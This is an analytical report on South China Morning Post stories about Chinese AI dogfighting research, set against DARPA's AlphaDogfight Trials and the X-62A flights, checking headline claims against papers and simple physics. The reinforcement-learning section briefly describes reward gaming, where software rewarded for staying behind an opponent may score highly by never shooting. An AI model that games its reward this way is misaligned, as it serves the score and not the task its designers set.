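# Stephen Chen's South China Morning Post stories on Chinese AI dogfighting research

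## Who Stephen Chen is and what his air combat stories report

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. He has worked for the newspaper since 2006 and covers research inside China, much of it military, often drawing on papers in Chinese journals. Since January 2022, he and his newspaper have published a handful of stories about Chinese research on artificial intelligence for air combat. Several concern an AI pilot, software that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres during a fight without a person steering. The Chinese software usually wins in these stories. Most of the fights were simulated on a computer, but one was a real flight between two small drones.

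### How Chen makes a story

SCMP describes Chen as an investigator of major research projects who has produced many exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". Fifty stories appeared under his byline between 27 July 2025 and 5 April 2026, on subjects including thorium reactors, a gold deposit in Xinjiang, a drone that fires an infantry rifle and a microwave weapon that might threaten satellites. Many start from a paper in a peer-reviewed Chinese journal.

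*AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, a story unrelated to air combat, clearly shows the method. Chen opens with the large claim that researchers have made significant progress towards an AI that designs hypersonic weapons by itself. Chen then reports what the machine did: it picked out most of the shock waves in wind tunnel tests without instructions on what to look for. The story names the lead researcher, Le Jialing, his institute, the journal and the day of publication, and Chen adds from open sources that Le has advised the Chinese military for more than three decades.

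Chen's air combat stories also compare Chinese systems with American ones. The earliest, *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights*, from January 2022, covers a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre (CARDC), a People's Liberation Army research institute in Sichuan, whose system supposedly learned 5,000 times faster than its American counterpart. Software from the Maryland company Heron Systems went through more than 4 billion rounds of training before it beat human opposition in a simulator in 2020. The Sichuan team reported 800,000 simulations, and the 5,000 figure comes from dividing the first number by the second. The comparison is meaningful only if a "round" and a "simulation" are the same unit of experience. Chen wrote the story quickly. *CHINA-PLA*, a news note from the Indian research centre CCAS, dates the paper to 28 January and the story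 to 30 January.

Chen occasionally cites outside experts. In a September 2025 story on defending warships against drone swarms, he wrote that "some experts" had likened the plan to a Great Wall. But SCMP quoted only the Chinese researchers in its 2023 story on the drone fight and in a 2025 story on infrared tracking. In such cases, readers get a team's translated account of its own test, and the journal's peer review is the only independent check on it.

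SCMP's biography of Chen doesn't state his opinion of military AI, and his stories don't show it either. In *Breaking the black box* (2024), he calls a piece of Chinese work "certain to change the face of air battles". This tells readers why the work matters, which a reporter can do whether he welcomes the prospect or dreads it.

### The stories and the tests behind them

*Breaking the black box* is more about explanation than winning. A team in Xian was building an air combat system that could explain its decisions to a human, which the usual kinds of AI do poorly. The comparison with the United States partly favours the Americans. Chen wrote that the United States had begun testing AI in air combat earlier, and that its test pilots had already flown with AI while China was still flying drones against each other.

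A year before that, Chen (2023), in *Chinese AI simulates hypersonic air battle, offering surprising tactic*, reported a computer simulation in which an aircraft at Mach 11, eleven times the speed of sound, met a fighter at Mach 1.3, close to the top speed of an F-35. The simulation favoured speeding ahead of the enemy and launching a missile backwards over the instinctive choice of flying straight at it. EurAsian Times' *China ‘Shoots Down’ F-35-Like Fighter In Simulated Hypersonic Air Combat* attributes the work to a team led by Liu Yanbin at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. SCMP's headline uses the word "dogfight", which is a stretch because the tactic's advantage is striking from far away.

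The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, which Asia Times dates to March 2023, brought the flight test to English readers. An AI pilot flew one small drone, and a human on the ground steered the other by remote control. SCMP at one point calls the fight a "simulation", although both aircraft were real. The error matters because a mock fight between real aircraft is a very different kind of evidence from a fight inside a computer.

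The last story, *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025), is an SCMP report reprinted by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. It describes software from a research arm of Norinco, China's biggest arms supplier. The software looks for small rudder and elevator movements in infrared images of an enemy jet and predicts where the jet will go next, but it does not fly an aircraft. The researchers stressed that it was meant to improve weapon aiming, and SCMP gave automated anti-aircraft guns as a possible use.

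| Date | Headline | Byline | Institute | Journal | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2022 | Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights to drones | Chen | CARDC | Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica | Simulated fight |
| 28 February 2023 | Chinese AI simulates hypersonic air battle, offering surprising tactic for winning Mach 11 dogfight | Chen | Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Journal of Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Simulated fight |
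| March 2023 | AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report | South China Morning Post; author unconfirmed | CARDC | Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica | Flight test |
| 2024 | Breaking the black box | Chen | A team in Xian; institute unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| March 2025 | China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win | SCMP, in The Star; author unconfirmed | Northwest Institute of Mechanical & Electrical Engineering (Norinco) | Journal of Gun Launch & Control | Image analysis, tested in simulation |

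Chen's byline is certain for three of the five stories. The circulating copies of the drone and infrared stories name no author, so this report credits them to SCMP alone.

None of the fifty stories from July 2025 to April 2026 is about an AI pilot. The closest, from 6 September 2025, reports a real flight test of a radar that used AI to keep tracking a target through heavy jamming. The table leaves out two similar reports on other sites because no evidence links them to Chen: EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 ‘Defeats’ U.S. F-22 Raptor In Simulated Fight Between Stealth Fighters* and a 2023 article in The Star on a simulated attack against the American B-21 bomber.

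### What happens in a dogfight

A dogfight, which air forces also call within-visual-range combat, is air combat at close range in which each aircraft manoeuvres to get behind the other. A fighter's gun points forward, so only the pilot behind can shoot. A hard turn brings the nose round quickly but loses speed, and a slow aircraft turns badly and cannot climb away. Diving restores speed but loses height, and a pilot near the ground has no room to dive. Much of the skill lies in making the opponent lose speed and height first. In the 2023 drone fight, the human tried a "rolling scissors", in which the pilot in front slows suddenly and changes course, hoping that the pursuer will overshoot.

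Fortune (2020) reported that the simulated F-16s in that year's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, flew at more than 500 miles an hour and pulled 9 G, or nine times the force of gravity. In a real cockpit, such turns put severe strain on the pilot and drain blood from the brain. The human in the contest felt none of this because he sat on the ground in a virtual reality headset. A simulated laser beam replaced each aircraft's gun.

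Long-range missiles can let a fighter avoid close combat, but the CARDC team behind the drone fight said training for it still matters because stealth and electronic jamming will push 25 to 40 per cent of future air combat back to close range. That figure is the team's own estimate, and its work depends on close combat mattering.

### How reinforcement learning trains an AI pilot

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes, so nobody has to write out the rules of dogfighting. The software starts by flying more or less at random, and a training program adjusts it over a huge number of attempts towards the choices that led to higher rewards.

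During each fight, a loop runs many times a second. The software receives a list of numbers, called an observation, which typically covers the aircraft's speed, height and attitude (where the nose points and how far the wings bank), and the enemy's distance, direction and closing speed. A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, turns the observation into an action. In some designs the action sets the stick, rudder and throttle, while in others it selects a manoeuvre from a list and a conventional autopilot flies it. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be a fraction of a second later and returns a new observation and a reward.

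The reward holds the designers' whole idea of a good fight. The plainest version gives +1 for a kill, −1 for losing the aircraft, and 0 at every other moment. Training searches for the weights that make the following total as large as possible on average:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on, while γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the software acts ten times a second, a victory ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a victory fifty seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Early in training, software that hardly ever wins learns almost nothing from a reward given only for victory. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way, such as for pointing the nose closer to the enemy's tail or staying within gun range.

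The small rewards also cause problems. If the software is rewarded a little for every second it stays behind an opponent, it may score highest by staying there and never shooting. Balancing the rewards takes many rounds of adjustment, and a mistake can produce software that fights badly despite a high score.

This training takes an enormous number of attempts. If each of the 800,000 simulations in the January 2022 story lasted ninety seconds, roughly the length of the 2023 drone fight, flying them one after another in real aircraft would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous flight, not counting refuelling and repairs. Many repairs would be needed, because a program early in its training constantly flies into the ground. A simulated crash only requires a restart. Simulators can also run faster than real time, with many copies side by side, so the same experience may take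 days.

### Why a win in simulation may not carry over to flight

A simulator uses a set of equations to approximate how an aircraft moves. The equations tend to be good in steady flight and much worse in the slow, violent, nose-high turns that can decide a dogfight, where the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. Over hundreds of thousands of fights, the training program rewards any maneuver that works in the simulator, including those that work only because the equations are wrong, such as a turn slightly too tight for any real airframe.

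A real aircraft also has to estimate the enemy's position from instruments that drift and jitter, while a simulator can supply it exactly. Sensor readings, computation and the movement of the control surfaces all add delay. At 500 miles an hour an aircraft covers about 22 metres in a tenth of a second, so software trained without lag will steer for a place the enemy has already left. Engineers can add noise, lag and random variations to the simulator during training, but this helps only against the errors they have thought of.

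An AI pilot can be trained on a large computer on the ground, but it then has to run on whatever the aircraft can carry. The Batch, an AI newsletter, describes a live trial of software from the American company EpiSci, which had previously run it only on ground-based hardware. The software controlled a simulated Chinese J-20 fighter against a human opponent. It ran well on the limited resources of a real aircraft and coped with real input from GPS and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Because the J-20 was simulated, the trial did not test whether the software could fly an airframe.

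CARDC's researchers described similar difficulties. According to the South China Morning Post, they wrote that limited computing on board can severely undermine an AI pilot, that the open world is less predictable than a ground simulator, and that engineers must account for the cost and danger of a crash. They also said there were hardly any reports of anyone taking the technology from theory to practice. Asia Times cites a May 2023 article in which Caitlin Lee and other American writers warned that training in a simulator may not reflect real combat or the complexity of dogfighting.

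The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit aboard. Fortune (2024) reported that the software first trains in a simulator, then flies the aircraft to test the results, and that the flight data goes back into the simulator for more training. Until you fly, the chief test pilot Bill Gray said, "it's all guesswork". Fortune also said there was no indication that China had found a way to test outside a simulator. SCMP had reported such a test with small drones fourteen months earlier, so the remark can hold at most for full-size aircraft.

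## Fights inside computers: the Chinese papers and the AlphaDogfight Trials

Chen compares the Sichuan system with the Heron Systems AI that beat a human in the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. DARPA ran the contest to find out whether software could learn to dogfight at all, as a first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its programme to put AI pilots into real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and hosted the fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's account.

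### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams entered, from large defence contractors to a firm of four people. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that they had less than a year to prepare. The final took three days in August 2020. On the first day the teams' AI pilots fought software the laboratory had written, and on the second they fought each other. The best four then met in a knockout, with twenty fights per match. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed Martin 16–4.

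That earned Heron five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Neither side started with an advantage, and Heron won all five. Most of the kills came quickly, at the merge, when two approaching aircraft pass each other. Banger, who flew with a joystick, had watched the earlier rounds and tried to dodge. In the last fight he survived the first few passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

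Heron won all five dogfights against the same pilot, Banger. In 2022 Chen wrongly wrote that it had defeated "the pilots", and a year later the South China Morning Post made the same mistake, writing that it had beaten "some of the most experienced F-16 pilots". Five wins over one pilot are weaker evidence about fighter pilots in general than wins over five different pilots would be, because they may partly reflect his choices that afternoon.

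The simulator also suited the software. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it from the side of Lockheed Martin, whose AI pilot came second. The simulator accepted new commands fifty times a simulated second. It supplied the opponent's position, speed and attitude with no sensor noise. Nobody fired any bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of it and inside a cone two degrees wide, at this rate per second:

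D = (3000 − d) / 2500

Here d is the distance in feet, so damage came five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. A pilot with a real gun has to save ammunition and aim ahead of a moving target, because shells take time to arrive, but neither was necessary in these simulated fights.

These rules made the head-on pass very valuable. Two aircraft each flying at 500 miles an hour towards each other close at about 1,470 feet a second and cross the whole damage zone in 1.7 seconds. A human has that long to bring the nose within one degree of the target. Software acting fifty times a second can make 85 corrections in that time, each from exact numbers. Banger used tactics close to those F-16 pilots learn, which are mostly about getting behind the enemy, but his opponent could kill him from the front. Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, credited the software with "superhuman aiming ability"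 (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

The organisers tried to be fair. The rules barred the AI pilots from learning during the tournament, and Banger was given a display with the enemy's range, altitude and closing speed, meant to match what the software received. But a human needs time to read a display. DeMay and colleagues concede that "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

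The result was probably not a fluke of Heron's design, because Lockheed Martin's AI pilot also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. Lockheed's AI took aggressive shots from the front and side too, so its win is further evidence that software can win under these rules, but little evidence that it could win under others. Mock said the trials were not "definitive". The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* reports that pilots and experts later questioned how far the results apply to real combat.

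### Learning 5,000 times faster

Chen's January 2022 story is almost certainly based on *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The paper went online in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* on Friday 28 January 2022, and Chen wrote that the Sichuan researchers had published in that journal "on Friday". Huang Jiangtao is the paper's contact author. EurAsian Times, retelling the story, names Huang as the lead author, although the journal lists Zhou Pan first.

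The 5,000 figure compares Heron's 4 billion training rounds with the Sichuan team's 800,000 simulations. *AI Versus Ace*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the 4 billion rounds as dogfights and equates them with roughly 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years contain about 379 million seconds, so each dogfight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The rounds must therefore be something smaller than fights, most likely single decisions by the software. Lockheed Martin used a rate of ten decisions a second for part of its own system. At that rate, 4 billion decisions come to 12.7 years of flying, close to the 12 years in *AI Versus Ace*.

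The comparison then turns on what the Sichuan team meant by a simulation.

| If one Sichuan "simulation" is | 800,000 of them amount to | Heron's 12 years is this many times as much |
|---|---|---|
| one decision, at ten a second | 22 hours of flying | about 4,700 |
| a fight of 90 seconds | 2.3 years | about 5 |
| a fight of 5 minutes | 7.6 years | about 1.6 |
| a fight of 12 minutes | 18 years | about 0.7 |

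They seem more likely to have been whole fights, because twenty-two hours is very little practice for software that starts by flying at random and ends up winning most of its dogfights. If they were, the advantage shrinks from a factor of thousands to about five, and it could vanish.

Pope and colleagues describe one of Lockheed Martin's training runs as tens of thousands of engagements. The finished AI pilot combined four networks, each needing its own training, so the total was larger, but it may well have been under 800,000. By number of fights, an American team had perhaps already matched the Sichuan figure in 2020. These counts also don't measure training time. Some of Lockheed Martin's networks took up to a month to train on a rented machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips, and a team with a slower simulator could run fewer fights and still wait longer.

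According to EurAsian Times, Huang attributed the speed to how the Sichuan system selected its training data. Older systems repeated their training rounds "blindly" on data that was mostly useless, while the Sichuan system used only the best data for the next round. The idea is sensible but was already known, and Lockheed Martin's software also stored its past experiences and prioritized the most significant. The Sichuan selection method may still be better, but testing that would require training two programs that differ only in how they choose data, in the same simulator and against the same opponents.

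The American and Chinese fights also differed in length and outcome. In the Sichuan team's showpiece fight, between simulated J-10 fighters, a human pilot had the advantage for 30 seconds and then could not shake off the AI for more than 12 minutes. The AlphaDogfight rules stopped every fight at five minutes and called it a draw if both aircraft were still flying. Staying behind an opponent for 12 minutes takes skill, but it isn't a kill, and Heron's software usually got a kill in a pass or two. CNA, an American research organisation, summarised the Sichuan result as the AI winning most encounters with a human pilot. Chen described the test as a drone against a jet fighter, a description that would also fit a program flying the jet.

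How much training the software needs also depends on what it controls. Software that picks from a short list of manoeuvres has far less to learn than software that moves the stick, rudder and throttle. Pope and colleagues note that most earlier studies of this kind either gave the software such high-level choices or used a crude simulator. Either would cut the number of training rounds without improving the learning method.

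### Firing backwards at Mach 11

In Liu Yanbin's simulation, the hypersonic aircraft did best by racing ahead of the fighter and firing backwards. Earlier simulations, Chen wrote, had favoured flying straight at the fighter. According to The Defense Post's *China Neutralizes ‘F-35-Like’ Fighter in Hypersonic Air Battle Simulation*, the aircraft got 30 kilometres ahead, launched a missile "over the shoulder" and ended the battle in less than eight seconds.

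The tactic is less surprising once you work out how badly such an aircraft turns. The radius of a turn is

r = v² / a

where v is the speed and a the sideways acceleration. At high altitude, Mach 11 is about 3,300 metres a second. In a 9 G turn, which is brutal for any airframe, the radius would be over 120 kilometres. The fighter at Mach 1.3 could turn in less than two. An aircraft like this cannot dogfight in the ordinary sense, so any good tactic for it will use speed and avoid turning. Getting in front also makes the target fly towards the missile, which shortens the missile's journey.

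The eight seconds are harder to accept. The hypersonic aircraft gains roughly 2.9 kilometres on the fighter every second, so if it starts level, it needs about ten seconds to get 30 kilometres ahead. At launch, the missile is still moving away from the fighter at 3,300 metres a second. To hit within eight seconds, it would have to stop, reverse and average about 3,400 metres a second in the other direction, which is far beyond any air-to-air missile. The eight seconds probably refer to something more modest, such as the time the aircraft took to reach a firing position. That would fit the team's statement that the aircraft can launch from "a long distance in front of the target".

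The result therefore depends on equipment assumed in the simulation. The Defense Post notes that aircraft at Mach 5 and above lack fire-control systems for launching missiles at long range. The tactic needs such a system, a missile that can leave an aircraft at Mach 11 and turn round, and a fighter that keeps flying towards the launch point. A pilot who saw the missile coming might turn away. A simulation can still show which tactic works best under these assumptions, which is reasonable to study before anyone builds the aircraft, but it gives little evidence of what would happen to a real F-35.

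### Explaining the AI pilot's decisions

Deep reinforcement learning produces a network of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the aircraft turned left. In his 2024 story on the Xian team's system, Chen wrote that China had overcome this hurdle, which had baffled militaries for years. But the summary at the top of his story describes the researchers as still "creating" the system, so although it may contain a real advance, it cannot have solved the problem.

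The team's method, tests and any win rate remain unconfirmed, and a win rate would not do much to support this claim. An explanation is useful to a pilot only if it gives the real cause of a move, and software can attach a plausible explanation to a turn it made for quite different reasons. A proper test would change the stated cause and see whether the move changes too. For instance, if the software turned left because the enemy was slow, a faster enemy should often produce a different move.

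Observers could already partly interpret the decisions of some American software from 2020. Lockheed Martin's AI pilot had three networks with distinct styles. One tried to hold a controlling position behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots and one took cautious shots. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues plotted these choices over the course of a fight, so an observer could see what the aircraft was attempting at each moment and when it switched from positioning to shooting. The plots did not explain why the fourth network made each choice.

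Chinese researchers have kept working on the problem since. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, combine software that trains against copies of itself with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that ends in an action. A person can follow the branches and see which answers led to the action. A tree short enough to read easily usually performs worse than a large network because it leaves out much of what the network can do, and a very long tree is nearly as hard to read as the network.

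### Predicting manoeuvres from infrared images

The March 2025 story in The Star has the grandest headline but covers the narrowest research. Existing methods predict an enemy jet's path by extending the one it has already flown, and they fail when the pilot suddenly does something new. Lin Zhiwei's team at Norinco's institute in Xianyang watched the rudder and elevators instead, because these have to move before the aircraft changes course.

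A modified version of YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in pictures, picks out the movement of the control surfaces in infrared images. A second network, called a long short-term memory network, then predicts the path from the sequence of movements. The team tested the system on two simulated F-15 manoeuvres, a steep climb after dropping weapons at low altitude and a violent series of jinks and dives. The targeting error fell below two metres, a tenfold improvement on older methods.

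The sensor is where the claim runs into trouble. SCMP reported that China's PS800 infrared sensor achieves the required resolution of 0.375 milliradians at 8 kilometres. A milliradian is a thousandth of a radian, and for small angles the width covered is the distance times the angle:

8,000 m × 0.000375 = 3 m

If the figure is the smallest angle the sensor can resolve, each point in the picture covers three metres. The F-15's rudder is 1.5 metres and its elevator two metres, according to SCMP, so each is smaller than one point. The whole jet, about 19 metres long, would be six or seven points from nose to tail. SCMP wrote of detecting "millimetre-level deformations", but the F-15 would have to be less than three metres from the camera for a millimetre to fill one point. The sensor would have to be within 400 metres to show the rudder ten points wide, which is still a poor picture.

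The two-metre error is still possible. Software can often locate the centre of a blur to within a fraction of a pixel, so it may track the jet well at 8 kilometres. But the method also depends on seeing which way the rudder has moved, which is much harder. The simulated images may have been sharper than the real sensor's, or the real working range may be far shorter. A test with recorded infrared video of a manoeuvring jet would show which.

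SCMP reported that the software predicted each change of path within milliseconds, "leaving no window for evasion". The claim about evasion cannot be right at long range for anti-aircraft guns, which SCMP suggested as a use. A shell travelling a kilometre a second takes at least eight seconds to cover 8 kilometres, and the pilot can move the rudder many times before it arrives. A prediction from the control surfaces helps most at short range, when the shell is in the air for a second or two. The team's stated purpose, better aiming, is also much more modest than ending human pilots' last hope. The tests used set flight profiles, with no human trying to fool the software.

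### A Chinese test against people

*Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* (2025), a paper outside Chen's stories, offers a clearer test of software against humans. It comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian, working with a unit of the People's Liberation Army and a national aircraft laboratory. The team used a detailed model of an F-16 built from open aerodynamic data, so its AI pilot learned to fly the same type of aircraft as Heron's. The AI trained against copies of itself and on tasks of rising difficulty, with tactics from human experts and extra rewards for trying unfamiliar things.

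The AI pilot won more than 90 per cent of its fights against software trained by older methods, and over 75 per cent on average against people in a simulator with a 3D display. Its flight paths resembled those of human pilots, and the team suggests using it to train them. Heron's software won by flying unusually close and shooting from odd angles. Those tactics are good for winning a contest, but they would make it a strange training opponent for a pilot preparing to fight other humans.

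Five fights are too few to show that an AI pilot with a 5–0 record is better than one with a 75 per cent win rate. An AI pilot that wins three-quarters of its fights will win five in a row about 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24), and one that wins only 55 per cent will do so about once in twenty tries. The opponents' skill matters more than either score, because beating a Weapons Instructor Course graduate three times in four would be a greater feat than beating a novice every time.

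## Fights with real aircraft: the 2023 Chinese drone duel and the American X-62A

In March 2023, SCMP reported a duel between a small fixed-wing drone flown by an AI and a drone steered by a human on the ground. The AI ran aboard its drone on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a low-power computer about the size of a credit card. The story was based on *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the CARDC group that had reported 800,000 simulations a year earlier. All details of the fight come from SCMP's account.

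### Ninety seconds in the air

The human moved first, according to the South China Morning Post. The AI countered and settled close behind him. He then dived, hoping the software would follow him into the ground, but it took up an "ambush position" and waited for him to pull up. This tactic makes sense because a diving aircraft has to level out eventually, so a pursuer that keeps its height can predict roughly where the target will go and then trade height for speed. The human tried other maneuvers, including the rolling scissors, but couldn't shake off the AI. The team called off the fight after about 90 seconds.

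Ninety seconds is a long time for aircraft this small. SCMP gave no speed, but if the drones flew at 30 metres a second and turned at 3 G, their turns would have a radius of about 30 metres and a full circle would take a little over six seconds. The human would have had time to fly a dozen circles while evading, and the AI would have had plenty of chances to make a mistake.

SCMP wrote that the AI was "apparently predicting his intention" when it responded to the human pilot's first move, but the AI may only have reacted quickly. To an observer on the ground, software that responds within milliseconds to the other aircraft's bank looks much like software that predicted the turn. To show that the AI predicted the move, the team would need a flight log in which the AI's command came before the human's drone began the maneuver.

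The Jetson let the AI make 1,000 decisions a second, twenty times the command rate in the AlphaDogfight simulator. Most of those decisions probably made little difference, because the small electric motors that move a drone's control surfaces take about a tenth of a second to swing them through their range. The high rate is useful because it shortens the delay between a change in the fight and the AI's first response.

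Huang's team also said software has an advantage over people because it doesn't suffer in hard turns and isn't afraid of being hurt. Neither difference can explain this result, since the human sat on the ground, felt no G forces and risked only a drone.

### What counted as winning

SCMP reported no shots, real or simulated, and no score. The AI won in the sense that it stayed behind the human until the team stopped the fight. SCMP didn't give the distance between the drones or the angle of the AI drone's nose, so readers can't tell whether it was ever in a position to fire. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an aircraft that spent ninety seconds behind its opponent without reaching a firing position would have scored nothing.

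The story describes one fight. It leaves out whether there were others, where the drones started and how good the human was. An AI evenly matched with the human would win a single fight half the time. If the team ran several fights, it might also have described the best one, which would make even a clear win less informative.

The human pilot's view of the fight matters most, and SCMP doesn't say whether he watched through a camera on the drone or from the ground. A camera gives a narrow view, so he couldn't have seen an opponent behind the drone unless he had another display. From the ground, it is hard to judge which of two small aircraft is nearer. Either way, he had to steer over a radio link. If the link and his reaction together took 0.3 seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel nine metres before it responded, several times the length of a small aircraft. The AI ran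 on board, so its commands had no radio delay.

The AI may also have had better information. It used data from sensors "on board the aircraft or from the ground", so it is unclear how it located its opponent. Two friendly drones can easily report their satellite-navigation positions by radio, and software that receives these reports doesn't have to find the opponent. An enemy fighter would not report its position, and it might jam the radio link.

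The duel is good evidence that the software could fly a real drone and stay behind another one, but much weaker evidence that it made better tactical decisions than its human opponent, because the conditions may have favoured it heavily. The team could have tested how much the conditions mattered by putting a second human at the same controls, or by giving the AI the same delay and view as its opponent. Repeating the fight with the starting positions swapped would also have helped.

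### From a simulation paper to a flight test

The journal record suggests that SCMP's word "simulation" is a slip. The group's earlier paper, by Zhou and colleagues, has "simulation" in its title, while the later one has "test". A title alone isn't conclusive, since engineers also test software on the ground. But SCMP describes a computer installed in an aircraft and a test flight before the team submitted its paper, so the fight was flown and only the training was simulated.

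The journal received the earlier paper on 2 December 2021 and the later one on 8 October 2022. Five of the later paper's eight authors also worked on the earlier one, so largely the same group seems to have gone from a simulation paper to a flight in about ten months. Small drones make that speed possible because a crash costs little and endangers few people. The journal accepted the later paper on 15 February 2023 and dates its publication to 24 February, three days before the date SCMP gives. Its contact author is Huang Jiangtao, whom SCMP calls Huang Juntao.

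The reference list contains some clues to the method. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper that introduced TD3, a form of reinforcement learning suited to smooth controls such as a throttle. TD3 trains two networks to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring and uses the lower estimate, because a single network tends to overestimate the reward, which teaches the software to favour actions that don't earn it. They also cite prioritised experience replay, in which training returns more often to the past moments that the software predicted badly. This resembles the selective use of data that Huang had credited for the earlier system's speed. The citations don't prove that the team used either method, but both would fit.

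Another reference is a Chinese paper on a library of dogfight manoeuvres and the control system that flies them. Such a system may explain SCMP's statement that the AI's decisions did not depend on a particular aircraft's hardware. If a conventional autopilot flies the manoeuvres that the AI chooses, engineers can move the AI to another aircraft by changing the autopilot.

A later experiment supports this conclusion. In *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle based on deep reinforcement learning*, Quan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a neural network in direct control of a scaled model aircraft. Zhang Sheng and Huang Jiangtao are both co-authors. The network commanded only the elevator and thrust, so it could control climbs, dives and speed but not turns. The team called the results a preliminary verification. If direct control was still at this stage in 2026, a conventional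 autopilot probably did the detailed flying in the 2023 duel.

SCMP went further and wrote that the AI pilot could operate on almost any fighter jet in the Chinese military's hangars. The software might well connect to those jets, but an AI that has learned when to turn and when to save speed in a small drone would have to learn it again in a simulator that models the jet. An F-16 at 550 miles an hour in a 5 G turn has a turning radius of over 1,200 metres, about forty times that of the imagined drone, and takes half a minute to complete a circle.

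### The X-62A meets a real opponent

The American programme started with the harder aircraft, a jet, but didn't face a real opponent until later. In December 2022, an AI pilot flew the X-62A on numerous missions, including close-range combat, with a human aboard to oversee it. It fought "phantom targets", simulated aircraft that couldn't collide with anyone and whose exact positions were available from the computer. These flights tested whether the software could handle a real jet, with much less risk than a fight between two.

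*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, dates the X-62A's first AI-controlled dogfight to September 2023. Its opponent was an F-16 with a pilot in the cockpit. The Chinese team had flown its AI against a human-steered aircraft at least eleven months earlier, before October 2022, although the American test was far more demanding. The American program, ACE, had planned to move from simulation to unmanned aircraft and then to modified fighters, so the Chinese drone duel resembles its middle step.

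Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A's front seat in May 2024. The aircraft flew at more than 550 miles an hour, put him under 5 G and came within 1,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16, nearly nose to nose. Two jets flying straight at each other at that speed would cover 1,000 feet between them in about 0.6 seconds. A mistake could kill everyone aboard both aircraft, which is why the X-62A carries safety pilots. The software has to fight without hitting its opponent, which an AI pilot in a simulator need not do unless its designers penalise collisions.

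Kendall's flight was partly a public show of confidence. He said afterwards that he would trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The Associated Press and NBC witnessed the flight and agreed not to report it until it was over. Their presence makes it much harder to doubt that the flight happened, but Kendall's impression as a passenger is a poor measure of how well the software fights.

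### How often the American software won

Copp doesn't say who won in September 2023, or who won with Kendall aboard. She reports that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but she gives no scores, and other versions may have lost. DARPA (2026) claims that the flights "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight", which could be true even if the AI lost.

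By May 2024, there had been about two dozen flights like the first dogfight. A Chinese survey of the field, *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), counts 21 test flights and 100,000 changes to critical software. The two counts of flights may overlap. The changes average nearly 5,000 per flight, so the software on the last flight was probably quite different from the software on the first. Even a published win rate would then combine the results of several AI pilots, and the latest might be much better than the average.

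The survey also says the X-62A's software outperformed human pilots, but its figures are inconsistent. It lists the software's response time as less than a microsecond, and elsewhere lists the response time of ACE software as 1/300 of a human pilot's decision cycle. Both can be true only if a human pilot decides in less than 0.0003 seconds. Copp's vaguer statement is better evidence because she reported from the base where the aircraft flew.

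| | Chinese drone duel | X-62A dogfights |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before October 2022 | From September 2023 |
| Aircraft | Small fixed-wing drone; size and speed not reported | Modified F-16; over 550 mph and 5 G in May 2024 |
| Opponent | A similar small drone | A full-size F-16 |
| Opposing pilot's position | On the ground, by remote control | In the cockpit |
| People aboard the AI's aircraft | None | Safety pilots |
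| Weapons | No shots reported | No shots reported |
| Repetitions | One fight described | About two dozen flights by May 2024 |
| Reported result | AI stayed behind for about 90 seconds | Some versions beat humans; no scores |
| Disclosure | Journal paper and SCMP story | Official statements; reporters watched the May 2024 flight |

The Chinese team disclosed more than the Americans about how its fight went, but less about the aircraft. Neither published enough for an outsider to work out how often its AI pilot would beat a competent human.

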